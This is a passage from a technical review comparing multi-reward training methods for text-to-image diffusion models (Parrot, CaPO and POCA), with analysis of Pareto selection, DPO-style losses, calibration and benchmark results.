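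The version that trains only the image model is the best test of selection's effect, because it doesn't involve the expander. It raised the average of the four rewards by nearly 23%, against 0.6% for DPOK. It also beat DPOK on each reward, so it would win under any positive weights. But aesthetics and human preference account for 92% of the rise in the total, while sentiment barely moved.

The full system has a slightly lower average than the version without an expander. Neither dominates the other, because the full system is better on three rewards and much worse on prompt match. Part of that loss may come from the measurement, since an image of a cat reading a book in a garden resembles the text "a cat reading a book" less closely than an image without the garden. Removing the user's prompt from the guidance formula had a modest effect, lowering prompt match from 0.1667 to 0.1623 and the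 average from 0.3901 to 0.3833.

Training on human preference alone gave the highest preference score in the table, but lower scores than the full system on every other metric. This is good evidence for using several rewards, but it doesn't favor one way of combining them over another.

The gains also depended heavily on the style of prompt. An image model trained with the expander lost most of its advantage when it received the original prompts, averaging 0.3354. Combining an expander with an image model trained separately on short prompts gave 0.3404, below the 0.3474 for the same kind of expander with an untrained image model. Whatever the image model learned from short prompts didn't carry over to long ones. Lee and colleagues take this as an argument for training the two networks together, which seems right, but it also suggests that the large gain on short prompts is narrow.

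Raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the original prompt and five images, one each from Stable Diffusion, DPOK, Promptist, Parrot and Parrot without the expander. There were 100 prompts, with 20 rounds of rating each. Raters chose the best image for aesthetics, overall preference, prompt match and positive emotion, and most often chose the full Parrot system on all four. The prompt match result contradicts the CLIP scores, which put Parrot well below plain Stable Diffusion. Either CLIP penalized harmless additions or the raters judged prompt match more leniently when images were attractive.

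### How much of this is due to selection?

The comparison with DPOK can't answer that, because the two methods differ in several other ways. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) designed DPOK for a single reward. Its update also penalizes distance from the starting model, and Parrot's formula doesn't. When they left this penalty out, training produced images with oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes, but a method without it can raise its measured rewards faster.

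DPOK was also difficult to scale up for this comparison. Fan, Watkins and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one prompt at a time, with 20,000 images for each. When they extended the method to 104 and 183 prompts, the score from their reward model rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and from 0.13 to 0.58, respectively. For these runs they added a second network that predicted the reward and served as a baseline, and they warned that training on many prompts needed more time, tuning and engineering. Parrot's training set has 1.2 million prompts. A gain of 0.6% may mean that DPOK had learned very little under these conditions.

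The average score in the last column of the table supports this. It is an equal-weight sum of the four rewards, which is what DPOK was trained to increase. If a different method achieves a much higher value of the same sum with the same image model, then DPOK stopped far short of what was possible. The penalty may also have held it back. The result therefore reflects how well that training run worked, and is only weak evidence of what a weighted sum can achieve when optimized well.

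Lee and colleagues also plotted the four rewards during training for Parrot and for two weighted sums, one with equal weights and one with a weight of 0.7 on aesthetics. Parrot improved steadily on all four. The weighted sums raised aesthetics and lowered sentiment. Lee and colleagues report in the caption of the plots that the weighted sums also lowered human preference, but in the main text that they raised it. In the PartiPrompts table, the equal-weight run scored very slightly above the starting model on both sentiment and human preference.

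All the scores in the table come from the kinds of reward that Parrot was trained on, so they can't reveal reward hacking. Ba and colleagues also object that an average can rise while many individual images get worse on some reward. They propose measuring the share of images that dominate the baseline's image for the same prompt. They also tested how well reward models predict which image people prefer. CLIP was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 88.5% for the best model they tested. CLIP was built to measure how well an image matches its text, so this result doesn't mean it fails at that task. But as with image A, an image needs the top score on only one reward to survive selection, so CLIP alone can keep a bad image in the training set.

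The user study is independent of the reward models, but it compared five whole systems, and none of them was Parrot without the selection of non-dominated images.

Lee and colleagues' most direct evidence for selection comes from comparing Parrot with a version trained without it. They generated 1,000 images from prompts naming only common animals. When Parrot was given only the aesthetics marker or only the prompt-match marker, its images scored higher on that reward. With both markers, the scores were balanced and better across the rewards than those of the version without selection. In a second comparison, of example images, the full method kept details of the prompt that models trained on a single reward lost. Both comparisons favor selection, but they are plots and pictures from easy or hand-picked prompts, and the large PartiPrompts evaluation doesn't include the version without selection.

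Even if Parrot clearly beat that version, the gain might not come from dominance. Parrot's formula has no baseline, so without selection it reinforces every image by a similar amount. For the six images under an equal-weight sum, the standard deviation of the multipliers is only 21% of their mean. Setting the multipliers for D, E and F to zero raises that figure to 101%. Much of the benefit of selection could come from this sharper contrast between images, which a baseline would provide without discarding any of them. A useful control would keep the top quarter of each batch by weighted sum. If it did as well as Parrot, the benefit would not depend on selecting non-dominated images.

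Some later evidence points this way. In *POCA*, Fan and colleagues applied the same one-sided selection within GRPO, which has a baseline, and got 72.3% of English text right, compared with 72.5% for a weighted sum.

### From a non-dominated batch to a Pareto-optimal model

Lee and colleagues write that training on the non-dominated set "naturally encourages" the model to produce Pareto-optimal samples, but non-dominance depends on what else is in the batch. If a policy always produced image E, the worst of the six, every image in every batch would be non-dominated, since identical scores don't dominate each other. Selection would then discard nothing. This is much less of a problem with a batch of 256 than with a batch of six, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a better image, but only if the policy can already produce one. So a rising share of non-dominated images doesn't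 by itself show that the policy is improving.

Suppose Parrot's update worked perfectly and the policy could freely shift probability among the six images, separately for each marker. Under the prompt-match marker, selection always keeps A because no other image matches the prompt as well, and A also has the largest multiplier. Training would shift probability to A until the policy produced nothing else. Under the beauty marker, the same would happen with C. Training on each reward separately, without selection, would end with the same two images.

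In this idealized case, selection changes the path training takes but not the final result. A and C are both Pareto-optimal, so the claim holds in a narrow sense, but they are the extremes of the trade-off, and neither marker has B, the best compromise, as its target. Real networks share parameters between the markers, so training for one reward affects the images produced for another. The path may then matter a good deal, and discarding a dominated image like D could well help.

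The compromise among the rewards has to come from combining their markers. Each training batch carries only one marker, while the finished model normally receives all four, a combination that never occurs in training. The balance among the rewards therefore depends on how the network generalizes from single markers. The animal prompts suggest that it generalizes reasonably well from one marker to two. Parrot removes the choice of weights, but nothing in its update sets the balance or makes it optimal. The scale of the rewards still matters, as it does in a plain sum, because reward $k$ multiplies the gradient directly.

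The idea for the markers came from Lin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Set Learning for Expensive Multi-Objective Optimization*. They studied engineering design problems, such as trusses and disk brakes, where each test of a design is costly. Their method trains a small network that takes a list of weights $\lambda$, one per objective, and returns a design suited to those weights. Someone can then vary the weights and see the whole range of trade-offs. For each list of weights, the network learns to minimize the worst weighted shortfall:

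$$\max_i\; \lambda_i\,\big(f_i(x) - u_i\big)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the cost of design $x$ on objective $i$ and $u_i$ is a value slightly better than the lowest achievable cost. Lin and colleagues cite a theorem that justifies this choice. A design minimizes the expression for some positive weights if and only if no other design is strictly better on every objective. They add a small weighted sum to the expression to rule out designs that another one matches on some objectives and beats on the rest.

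Parrot borrows Lin and colleagues' idea of telling the network which objectives matter, but not the parts that support their theorem. Lin and colleagues draw ten random lists of weights at each training step, so their network trains on compromises as well as extremes, while Parrot's markers correspond only to the extremes. Their theorem also concerns exact solutions to the minimization above, and Parrot doesn't solve that problem or any other with a known link to the Pareto front.

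Lin and colleagues pick about five of 1,000 candidate designs to test, choosing those that should most enlarge the region of outcomes that the tested designs dominate. A candidate that nearly duplicates an existing design adds almost nothing to this region, even if it is non-dominated. Parrot has no equivalent criterion, so fifty nearly identical images can all be used for training and together pull the policy towards a single trade-off.

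## Preference pairs from the best and worst images (CaPO)

Parrot trains only on the non-dominated images. Calibrated preference optimization (CaPO) also uses the worst images, by pairing them with the best. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) generated and scored every image before training, so their method uses no policy gradient and no further sampling. Several of them also worked on Parrot, whose first author is a different Lee.

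### Direct preference optimization

CaPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs: two samples for one prompt, with a label for the better one. DPO has the same goal as GRPO, a high average reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before training. This problem has a known exact solution:

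$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Solving for $r$ shows that any policy implies a reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, it is $\beta h_\theta(y)$, where $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The prompt term cancels when two samples answer the same prompt. DPO also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a sample with reward $r$ beats one with reward $r'$ with probability $\sigma(r - r')$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss for a better sample $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ is then

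$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(y^+) - \beta h_\theta(y^-)\big)$$

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that this loss doesn't depend on how the samples were generated, so they can come from another model. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher reward.

For a finished image, $h_\theta$ is intractable. Diffusion-DPO, the version for image models, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the image and compares how well the two networks predict that noise:

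$$h_\theta(y) \approx v_t\,\big(\lVert \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} - \epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon \rVert^2\big)$$

Here $t$ is a randomly chosen noise level and $v_t$ is a positive weight. An update needs one noise level per image, whereas a policy gradient sums over all the denoising steps.

DPO ignores how much better the winner of a pair is. As *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) points out, reward gaps of 0.01 and 10 give the same preference signal. The loss also depends only on the difference between how well the network predicts the noise in the two images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) found that this difference can keep growing while the predictions get worse for both images, and the outputs drift towards oversaturated or distorted pictures.

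### From a group of images to training pairs

CaPO prepares its data and trains as follows:

1. The image model generates $N$ images for each prompt.
2. Every reward model scores every image.
3. The program converts each score into an average win rate against the other $N-1$ images.
4. Non-dominated sorting finds the non-dominated set and the bottom set.
5. The program removes images that belong to both sets. The rest of the non-dominated set become positives and the rest of the bottom set become negatives.
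6. Each training step draws a positive and a negative at random and updates the model on that pair.

Lee and colleagues call steps 4 to 6 frontier-based rejection sampling. The win rate of image $i$ on reward $k$ is

$$q_{i,k} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma\big(r_{i,k} - r_{j,k}\big)$$

It estimates how often the image would beat a random image from the starting model, if the reward model's scores followed the Bradley-Terry model. For the six example images, the result is:

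| Image | Win rate, prompt match | Win rate, beauty | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.603 | 0.383 | 0.493 | none (in both sets) |
| B | 0.545 | 0.529 | 0.537 | positive |
| C | 0.456 | 0.588 | 0.522 | positive |
| D | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.507 | none |
| E | 0.426 | 0.441 | 0.434 | negative |
| F | 0.456 | 0.559 | 0.507 | none |

The possible pairs are B with E and C with E. Removing A seems sensible because calling it good or bad would be arbitrary, whereas Parrot would reinforce it. Lee and colleagues' description is slightly ambiguous and could also mean that A is removed only from the positives. If no image in a group dominates any other, both sets contain the whole group and the prompt yields no pairs.

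In this example, each positive dominates the negative, but the method doesn't ensure that. If the group also contained an image G with 0.65 for prompt match and 0.15 for beauty, B would dominate G and G would dominate nothing, so G would join E as a negative. Pairing C with G would then mark C as better even though G matches the prompt much more closely. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, argue that such a pair trains the model in the wrong direction on any reward where the preferred image scores lower. Requiring dominance within each pair would avoid this, but they object that it wastes samples. Their method instead tells the network which image won on each reward. Trained only on conflicting pairs, it beat standard DPO trained on randomly chosen pairs, so conflicting pairs do contain useful information.

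For language models, *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) also addresses conflicting labels, by having the model generate Pareto-optimal answers for use in DPO pairs.

### What calibration changes

Converting scores to win rates can't change which images the method selects. Within a group, an image with a higher score $r_{i,k}$ also has a higher win rate $q_{i,k}$. Including each image's comparison with itself would add 0.5 to every image's total, which preserves their order, and would make each total the same increasing function of $r_{i,k}$. Dominance depends only on the order of the images on each reward, so it stays the same. When Lee and colleagues combine dominance selection with DPO, calibration has no effect, because DPO also ignores the size of the scores.

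Calibration matters in CaPO's own loss, which replaces the yes-or-no label with a numerical target. Let $\bar q(y)$ be an image's win rate averaged over all the rewards. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CaPO}} = \Big(\bar q(y^+) - \bar q(y^-) - \beta\,\big[h_\theta(y^+) - h_\theta(y^-)\big]\Big)^2$$

The target is 0.103 for B and E, and 0.088 for C and E. The loss penalizes the model for exceeding the target, whereas DPO always rewards a larger gap. Identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier method, uses the same squared loss with a target of 1 for every pair.

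In this loss, the average win rates alone determine which image gains probability and by how much. The labels "positive" and "negative" have no effect, because swapping the two images flips the sign of both differences and leaves the square unchanged. If training fitted all pairs perfectly, the policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\bar q/\beta)$, the solution for an equally weighted sum of win rates. Dominance determines which images the model learns from, but the intended trade-off comes from a weighted sum. In practice the selection can matter a good deal, because the network has to generalize from the best and worst images to images like D and F.

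Calibration also doesn't make the rewards independent of their units. If beauty scores ran from 0 to 10, the targets would become 0.26 for B and E and 0.36 for C and E, reversing their order. Win rates stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much one reward can dominate, but a reward with widely spread scores still counts for more. In a reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry assumption, a difference in scores represents the odds of winning. Two of the three reward models in the experiments were not trained this way, so the formulas that convert their scores into win rates act as hidden weights. VQAscore, which measures prompt match, gives a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and Lee and colleagues set the chance of beating an image with score $s'$ to $s/(s+s')$. A score of 0.9 then beats 0.6 only 60% of the time. For VILA, an aesthetics model with scores from 1 to 10, they use the ordinary formula,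 so a lead of one point wins 73% of the time.

Calibration does handle tiny differences well. In the earlier safety example, where GDPO magnified A's lead of 0.001, A's win rate would be 0.50025, which is almost neutral. *Pref-GRPO* also trains on win rates within a group, but it uses a separate model to compare each pair of images and counts every comparison as a full win or loss. This spreads the win rates of similar images across the range from 0 to 1, so the method relies on the comparison model judging small differences correctly.

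### Results with three rewards

Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M) on 100,000 prompts. They tried 8, 16 and 32 images per prompt and chose 16 to balance computation and performance, for a total of 1.6 million images per model. The rewards were VQAscore, VILA and MPS, a model of overall human preference.

They compared dominance selection with two alternatives. One added the three win rates and paired the image with the highest total with the one with the lowest. The other trained a separate model on each reward and merged the three networks. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons won against the starting model, as judged by MPS, VQAscore and VILA in that order:

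| Loss | Method for several rewards | SDXL | SD3-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum | 57.2 / 52.1 / 71.9 | 55.3 / 52.8 / 55.0 |
| DPO | Merged models | 56.5 / 52.2 / 74.3 | 56.1 / 54.7 / 63.4 |
| DPO | Dominance | 58.1 / 52.9 / 78.6 | 56.7 / 53.2 / 68.7 |
| IPO | Sum | 57.4 / 51.1 / 66.8 | 54.1 / 53.9 / 58.9 |
| IPO | Merged models | 55.4 / 52.0 / 70.3 | 55.6 / 53.5 / 60.4 |
| IPO | Dominance | 57.8 / 52.0 / 74.4 | 55.5 / 54.6 / 64.7 |
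| CaPO | Sum | 61.2 / 52.5 / 75.0 | 57.8 / 54.3 / 57.0 |
| CaPO | Merged models | 59.4 / 52.8 / 77.6 | 59.4 / 54.9 / 67.6 |
| CaPO | Dominance | 61.2 / 54.6 / 79.2 | 59.0 / 55.7 / 69.3 |

Dominance selection beat selection by the sum in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. This is much better evidence than Parrot offers, because both methods used the same loss, images and rewards. The gain averages 8.4 points on aesthetics but only about one point on each of the other two rewards.

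The comparison also changes both the selection rule and the number of pairs available for each prompt. The sum supplies one pair, while dominance selection draws from several positives and negatives. SDXL training ran for up to 10,000 steps with batches of 256, so the same prompt could come up about 25 times, and the sum would use the same two images each time. Some of the gain from dominance selection may therefore come from more varied data. Pairing the top few images by total win rate with the bottom few would test this. For the six example images, the sum picks B and E, and dominance adds only the pair of C and E.

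The loss function also mattered. With dominance selection, CaPO beat DPO on all six measures, while IPO did worse than DPO on five. IPO and CaPO differ only in their targets, so the benefit seems to come from giving each pair its own target rather than from squaring the error. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Towards General Preference Alignment* that a squared loss with a fixed target did worse than DPO's logistic loss, winning 54.8% of comparisons on CLIP score against 60.3% for the logistic loss.

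As usual, training on one reward improved that score at the expense of another. SDXL trained with DPO on VILA alone won 81.8% of comparisons on aesthetics but only 46.4% on prompt match. Training with CaPO on VILA alone gave 83.1% and 49.6%. Training CaPO on all three rewards reduced the aesthetics gain but slightly improved the other two scores compared with training on either of them alone.

The weight $v_t$ on each noise level, which is unrelated to Pareto selection, had the largest effect in the ablations. Lee and colleagues gave noisier levels more weight. With constant weighting, SDXL's three win rates fell from 61.2%, 54.6% and 79.2% to 56.5%, 51.8% and 70.8%. Each drop is larger than the loss from replacing dominance selection with the sum, and the same is true for SD3-M. All the methods in the table used the better weighting, so the weighting doesn't explain the differences between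 them.

Another experiment used 58,000 training prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between images, with PickScore as the only reward. CaPO scored 22.83 on PickScore and 0.838 on VQAscore, compared with 22.71 and 0.834 for Diffusion-DPO trained on the human choices. DPO trained on the same generated images as CaPO reached 22.74 on PickScore but scored lower on VQAscore, at 0.825.

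Most of these scores come from models that also supplied the rewards. GenEval wasn't used as a reward, and on it CaPO with all three rewards raised SDXL's score from 0.55 to 0.59 and SD3-M's from 0.68 to 0.71. The supplement to *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports a study in which human raters preferred CaPO's images to SDXL's 54.5% of the time, to SD3-M's 53.5%, and to Diffusion-DPO's 52.0%. The Diffusion-DPO result could easily be chance, with 200 prompts and five raters per prompt. All three win rates are far lower than the 79% on VILA, and the study didn't include a version trained on pairs chosen by the sum.

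### Fixing the pairs before training

Generating the images in advance saves a lot of computation because the reward models don't have to run during updates and several training runs can share one set of images and scores. Sharing them made it practical to compare three losses and tune $\beta$ for each. The win rates also keep a fixed meaning because they are always measured against the starting model.

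The pairs are made from the starting model's images, so they soon become outdated as training changes the model. Once the policy regularly produces images as good as B, learning that B is better than E helps little, and the program never searches for anything better than B. If the policy starts to produce distorted images, no reward model scores them and no new pairs correct the problem. Lee and colleagues limited the damage by checking win rates every 1,000 steps and keeping the best version. They acknowledge that training on fixed data often converges slowly and that the starting model limits what the trained model can learn. For example, CaPO could improve lettering in SD3-M, but hardly in SDXL.

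The cleanest test of this drawback is in the Flow-GRPO paper. Liu and colleagues trained with DPO on the best and worst image of each group. They generated the images either with the original model throughout or with a copy of the policy that they updated every 40 steps. Updating the copy gave better results, but Flow-GRPO outperformed both versions. Hu and colleagues also found an advantage for fresh images, which had a win rate of 81.0% on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, compared with 61.7% for fixed pairs. But that comparison favors fresh images, because the reward models used for testing had also ranked them, while the fixed pairs came from human choices in Pick-a-Pic.

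Refreshing the preference pairs even once can help. In *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (2025), DPO improved an image model's GenEval result by 9%, and repeating the process with images from the improved model increased the gain to 11%. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) found that repeated rounds greatly improved performance on prompts like those used in training but risked worsening it on others. It also found that choosing pairs from more images per prompt helped only up to a point. *GPDPO* (2026) goes further than periodic refreshing by building its pairs during reinforcement learning.

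Datasets of fixed preference pairs usually store only the finished images. In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also store the random noise that each image started from. This lets training estimate the path from noise to image more accurately, and they report better preference scores with substantially less training computation. CaPO generates its own images, so it could store this noise with almost no overhead.

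## Learning from both ends of a group (POCA)

CaPO learns from good and bad images, but it fixes its pairs before training begins. Pareto-optimal curriculum alignment (POCA) makes a similar selection during reinforcement learning, from images the current policy generates. Fan and colleagues built it for models that render legible text in images, such as signs and posters. The policy generates 16 images for each prompt, and only the non-dominated set and the bottom set affect the update. POCA also orders prompts from easy to hard, which accounts for much of its gain.

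In an ordinary GRPO run, 50 of 100 training samples had conflicting reward signals, which motivated Fan and colleagues' selection method. They blame these conflicts for unstable training and describe the method as a way to remove them.

### The task and its rewards

The starting model is AnyText (Tuo, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), which is built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Besides the prompt, it takes a picture of the requested words in a plain font and a map of where they should go.

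POCA uses three rewards. For lettering, a text-recognition program reads the words in the image, and these are compared with the requested words. The reward is $1 - d/m$, where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and $m$ is the length of the longer string. A sign that reads COFFE instead of COFFEE gets $1 - 1/6$, or about 0.83. A yes-or-no reward would give it zero, the same as gibberish. For the other two rewards, CLIP scores how well the image matches the prompt, and HPS-v2.1, a model trained on human ratings, scores visual appeal.

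Fan and colleagues assembled 20,000 training prompts from general scenes, photographs containing text, and posters. They trained a small set of added weights for 300 steps, with 50 denoising steps per image.

### Sorting in both directions

For each prompt, the program does the following:

1. The policy draws 16 images, and the three reward models score them.
2. A search in each direction finds the non-dominated set and the bottom set.
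3. The program computes every image's advantage from the whole group.
4. It sets the advantage to zero for images in neither set and updates the policy.

Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain the images in either set and $n(\mathcal{P})$ be their number. Let $L_i$ be GRPO's clipped term for image $i$, averaged over the denoising steps. The objective is the average of this term over $\mathcal{P}$, without the penalty on distance from the starting model:

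$$J_{\mathcal{P}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n(\mathcal{P})} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} L_i\Big]$$

Each $L_i$ still needs a single advantage for its image, so the rewards have to be combined somehow. Fan and colleagues describe their weighted-sum baseline as adding the three scores in equal proportions. But they also say that they strictly follow the training configuration of Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, who normalize each reward within the group and then add the results, as GDPO does before its batch step. The choice could matter because the lettering scores vary much more than the other two, so a plain sum would mostly reflect lettering. For the six example images, with two rewards, the two versions give:

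| Image | Set | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| B | non-dominated | +1.13 | +1.15 |
| C | non-dominated | +0.68 | +0.53 |
| D | neither | 0 | 0 |
| E | bottom | −2.03 | −2.05 |
| F | neither | 0 | 0 |

POCA keeps A, B, C and E and drops D and F. Both dropped images would otherwise have had small positive advantages. Dividing by four instead of six makes each remaining image count 1.5 times as much.

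POCA selects images by dominance, not by whether their rewards conflict. Three of the six images (A, C and F) are above the group mean on one reward and below it on the other. POCA keeps A and C, including the most extreme conflict in the group, and drops F. It also drops D, which has no conflict because it beats the mean on prompt match and equals it on beauty. Selection by dominance tends to keep images with extreme trade-offs because they are hard to dominate.

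### "Best" images with negative advantages

Fan and colleagues write that the non-dominated set provides positive signals and the bottom set negative ones, but their objective doesn't ensure this. Set membership decides only whether the objective includes an image, while the sign of the image's advantage comes from its combined score. Image A, for example, is in both sets. Training makes it less likely if the program adds the rewards before normalizing them, and very slightly more likely if the program normalizes them first.

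This also means that POCA still requires choosing weights, even if the choice is to make them equal. When the rewards are added first, A has a positive advantage only if the weight on prompt match is above 0.53, and C only if it is below 0.67, so all three non-dominated images are reinforced only between those two values. Fan and colleagues nevertheless list not having to balance weights as an advantage over weighted sums.

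How often the signs disagree with the labels depends on the rewards. If three rewards are independent and each is spread evenly over its range, a group of 16 would have six or seven non-dominated images on average, and about one of them would have a below-average total. By symmetry, about one image in the bottom set would have an above-average total. Conflicting rewards would produce more such cases, because images with similar totals would then rarely dominate one another. Fan and colleagues don't report how often these cases occurred in training.

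The harm may be modest, because an image like A, with a total near the average, has a small advantage whatever its sign. The mismatch is more serious for an image that barely leads on one reward and fails on the others. GRPO then pushes its probability down strongly, which is probably right, but this happens because of the weighted sum, not the Pareto selection.

### What selection adds

The most informative experiment trained the same model in four ways, all without ordering the prompts. One used the equally weighted sum of the rewards and all 16 images. The others used only the non-dominated set, as Parrot does, only the bottom set, or both. The resulting models were tested on the AnyText benchmark, which has 1,000 images in each language. Its metrics are sentence accuracy, the share of text lines with every character right, and text similarity, which gives partial credit in the same way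 as the lettering reward.

| Images used | Sentence accuracy | Text similarity | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *English* | | | | |
| All, weighted sum | 0.7246 | 0.8935 | 0.8970 | 0.2708 |
| Non-dominated set | 0.7227 | 0.8827 | 0.8990 | 0.2710 |
| Bottom set | 0.7274 | 0.8836 | 0.9019 | 0.2712 |
| Both sets | 0.7378 | 0.8923 | 0.8996 | 0.2700 |
| *Chinese* | | | | |
| All, weighted sum | 0.6782 | 0.8663 | 0.8138 | 0.2668 |
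| Non-dominated set | 0.6758 | 0.8655 | 0.8161 | 0.2674 |
| Bottom set | 0.6766 | 0.8656 | 0.8154 | 0.2671 |
| Both sets | 0.6867 | 0.8666 | 0.8163 | 0.2650 |

Training on both sets raised sentence accuracy over the weighted sum by 1.3 percentage points in English and 0.85 in Chinese. But the resulting model had the lowest HPS of the four in both languages, so it doesn't Pareto-dominate the weighted sum in either. Training on the bottom set alone also gave a higher CLIP score in English. Fan and colleagues nonetheless describe the model trained on both sets as the best overall on sentence accuracy, CLIP and HPS.

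Neither set alone improved sentence accuracy much. In English, accuracy fell 0.2 points relative to the weighted sum with the non-dominated set and rose 0.3 with the bottom set, but it rose 1.3 when training used both. A plausible reason is that training on one set mostly pushes the policy in a single direction, while training on both lets it learn what separates good images from bad ones. The bottom set alone was slightly better than the non-dominated set alone on all four English metrics, which fits the evidence from single-reward training that negative samples are useful. In Chinese, each was ahead on two metrics.

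In the training curves, the two-sided version had higher rewards than either one-sided version on all three measures, but its lead on HPS didn't carry over to the benchmark. The weighted sum kept up on HPS but fell behind on lettering and CLIP. If the program simply added the raw scores, lettering should have had the most influence, so this result fits better with normalizing each reward first.

### Could the differences be chance?

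Fan and colleagues give one score for each method and metric, with no repeated training runs or error bars. Tuo and colleagues drew the benchmark from data in which English images average about 4.1 lines of text and Chinese images 2.1, so the English test contains roughly 4,000 lines and the Chinese test roughly 2,000. If every line were an independent trial, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be about 1 point in English and 1.5 in Chinese, similar to the gains of 1.3 and 0.85 points. Testing both methods on the same prompts reduces this noise, but errors that cluster within an image increase it.

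That calculation covers only the noise in testing. Training with a different random seed would also produce a different model, and a single run per method can't show how much the scores would vary between seeds.

Differences in testing can be larger still. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, the original AnyText scored 0.7041 in English and 0.6452 in Chinese, compared with published scores of 0.7239 and 0.6923. They tested their own methods in the same way, so this doesn't bias the comparison between them, but comparisons with scores copied from other papers are unreliable.

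Another test generated eight images for each of 100 prompts per language and kept the one with the best lettering for each prompt, using CLIP and then HPS to break ties. Using both sets gave a sentence accuracy of 0.8491 in English and 0.8821 in Chinese, against 0.8418 and 0.8769 for both one-sided methods. If the totals were 411 English and 195 Chinese lines, which would fit these fractions, the lead was three lines in English and one in Chinese.

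A small improvement in lettering seems more likely than not, but repeated runs could easily overturn this conclusion. The accuracy gain appears in both languages, and the two-sided version improved more steadily than the weighted sum between steps 40 and 280, although snapshots of one run aren't independent. The benchmark also reads the text with a different recognition program from the one used in training, so the policy is less likely to have gained by exploiting quirks of its reward.

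### The easy-to-hard ordering of prompts

The full system does better than selection alone because of its prompt ordering. At the start of each of three stages, the current policy generates several images for every prompt, and the system ranks the prompts by difficulty using their average lettering reward. The top 30% count as easy and the bottom 30% as hard. After removing a few prompts at each extreme, the system draws 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard prompts in the first stage. By the last stage, the mix is 10% easy, 60% medium and 30% hard. Measuring difficulty across the whole set took about 15 hours on eight GPUs.

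Ordering raised English sentence accuracy from 0.7378 to 0.7651, a gain of 2.7 points and twice what selection had added. A single-stage version reached 0.7572. In Chinese, ordering raised accuracy from 0.6867 to 0.6942, a slightly smaller gain than selection's. Lettering gained the most, which makes sense because lettering alone defines difficulty. In English, CLIP fell from 0.8996 to 0.8985 and HPS from 0.2700 to 0.2694.

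Fan and colleagues state that POCA significantly improves all metrics. This is true relative to the original AnyText, whose English HPS score was 0.2624, but the full system scores below the weighted sum on HPS in both languages. They also didn't test the ordering with the weighted sum, so it is unclear whether plain GRPO would gain as much from the ordering without Pareto selection.

On a larger model, Glyph-SDXL-v2, selection raised sentence accuracy from 0.5950 to 0.6119 in English and from 0.6174 to 0.6653 in Chinese, and improved every other metric too. Ordering raised accuracy further, to 0.6218 and 0.6815. These results have a similar gap, because there was no weighted-sum run on this model, so the gain from selection could come from reinforcement learning in general. AnyText2, a newer model from the AnyText team, is more accurate in English than POCA, at 0.8122, though it scores lower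 on CLIP and HPS in that language.

In the human study, 22 people compared 50 sets of images from AnyText, the weighted sum and the full POCA system. They preferred POCA's images for text accuracy, prompt following and aesthetics, even though POCA scores slightly lower than the weighted sum on HPS. HPS may be a poor guide to such small differences. Xue and colleagues found that training on HPS alone tended to produce unnatural, "oily" images, so a slightly lower score needn't mean a less attractive picture. But the full system also includes prompt ordering, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

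### Simpler alternatives

A harmonic mean also penalizes images that do badly on one reward, and it discards nothing. Miao, Kothawade and colleagues (2024), in *Subject-driven Text-to-Image Generation via Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used it to balance an image's resemblance to reference photographs against its match to the prompt. In their example, one image scores 0.9 and 0.01 and another scores 0.7 and 0.21. The ordinary average is 0.455 for both, but the harmonic means are 0.020 and 0.323. Fan and colleagues extended the formula to three rewards:

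$$r = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{r_{\mathrm{lettering}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\mathrm{CLIP}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\mathrm{HPS}}}\right)}$$

Among the six example images, A's harmonic mean is only 0.18, lower even than E's 0.30. A's GRPO advantage drops from −0.23 to −1.70, so the policy clearly learns to avoid images with such lopsided scores.

| Measure | Harmonic mean | Both sets, no ordering | Both sets with ordering (POCA) |
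|---|---|---|---|
| *English* | | | |
| Sentence accuracy | 0.7400 | 0.7378 | 0.7651 |
| Text similarity | 0.8875 | 0.8923 | 0.8983 |
| CLIP | 0.9029 | 0.8996 | 0.8985 |
| HPS | 0.2678 | 0.2700 | 0.2694 |
| *Chinese* | | | |
| Sentence accuracy | 0.6908 | 0.6867 | 0.6942 |
| Text similarity | 0.8684 | 0.8666 | 0.8696 |
| CLIP | 0.8155 | 0.8163 | 0.8170 |
| HPS | 0.2672 | 0.2650 | 0.2653 |
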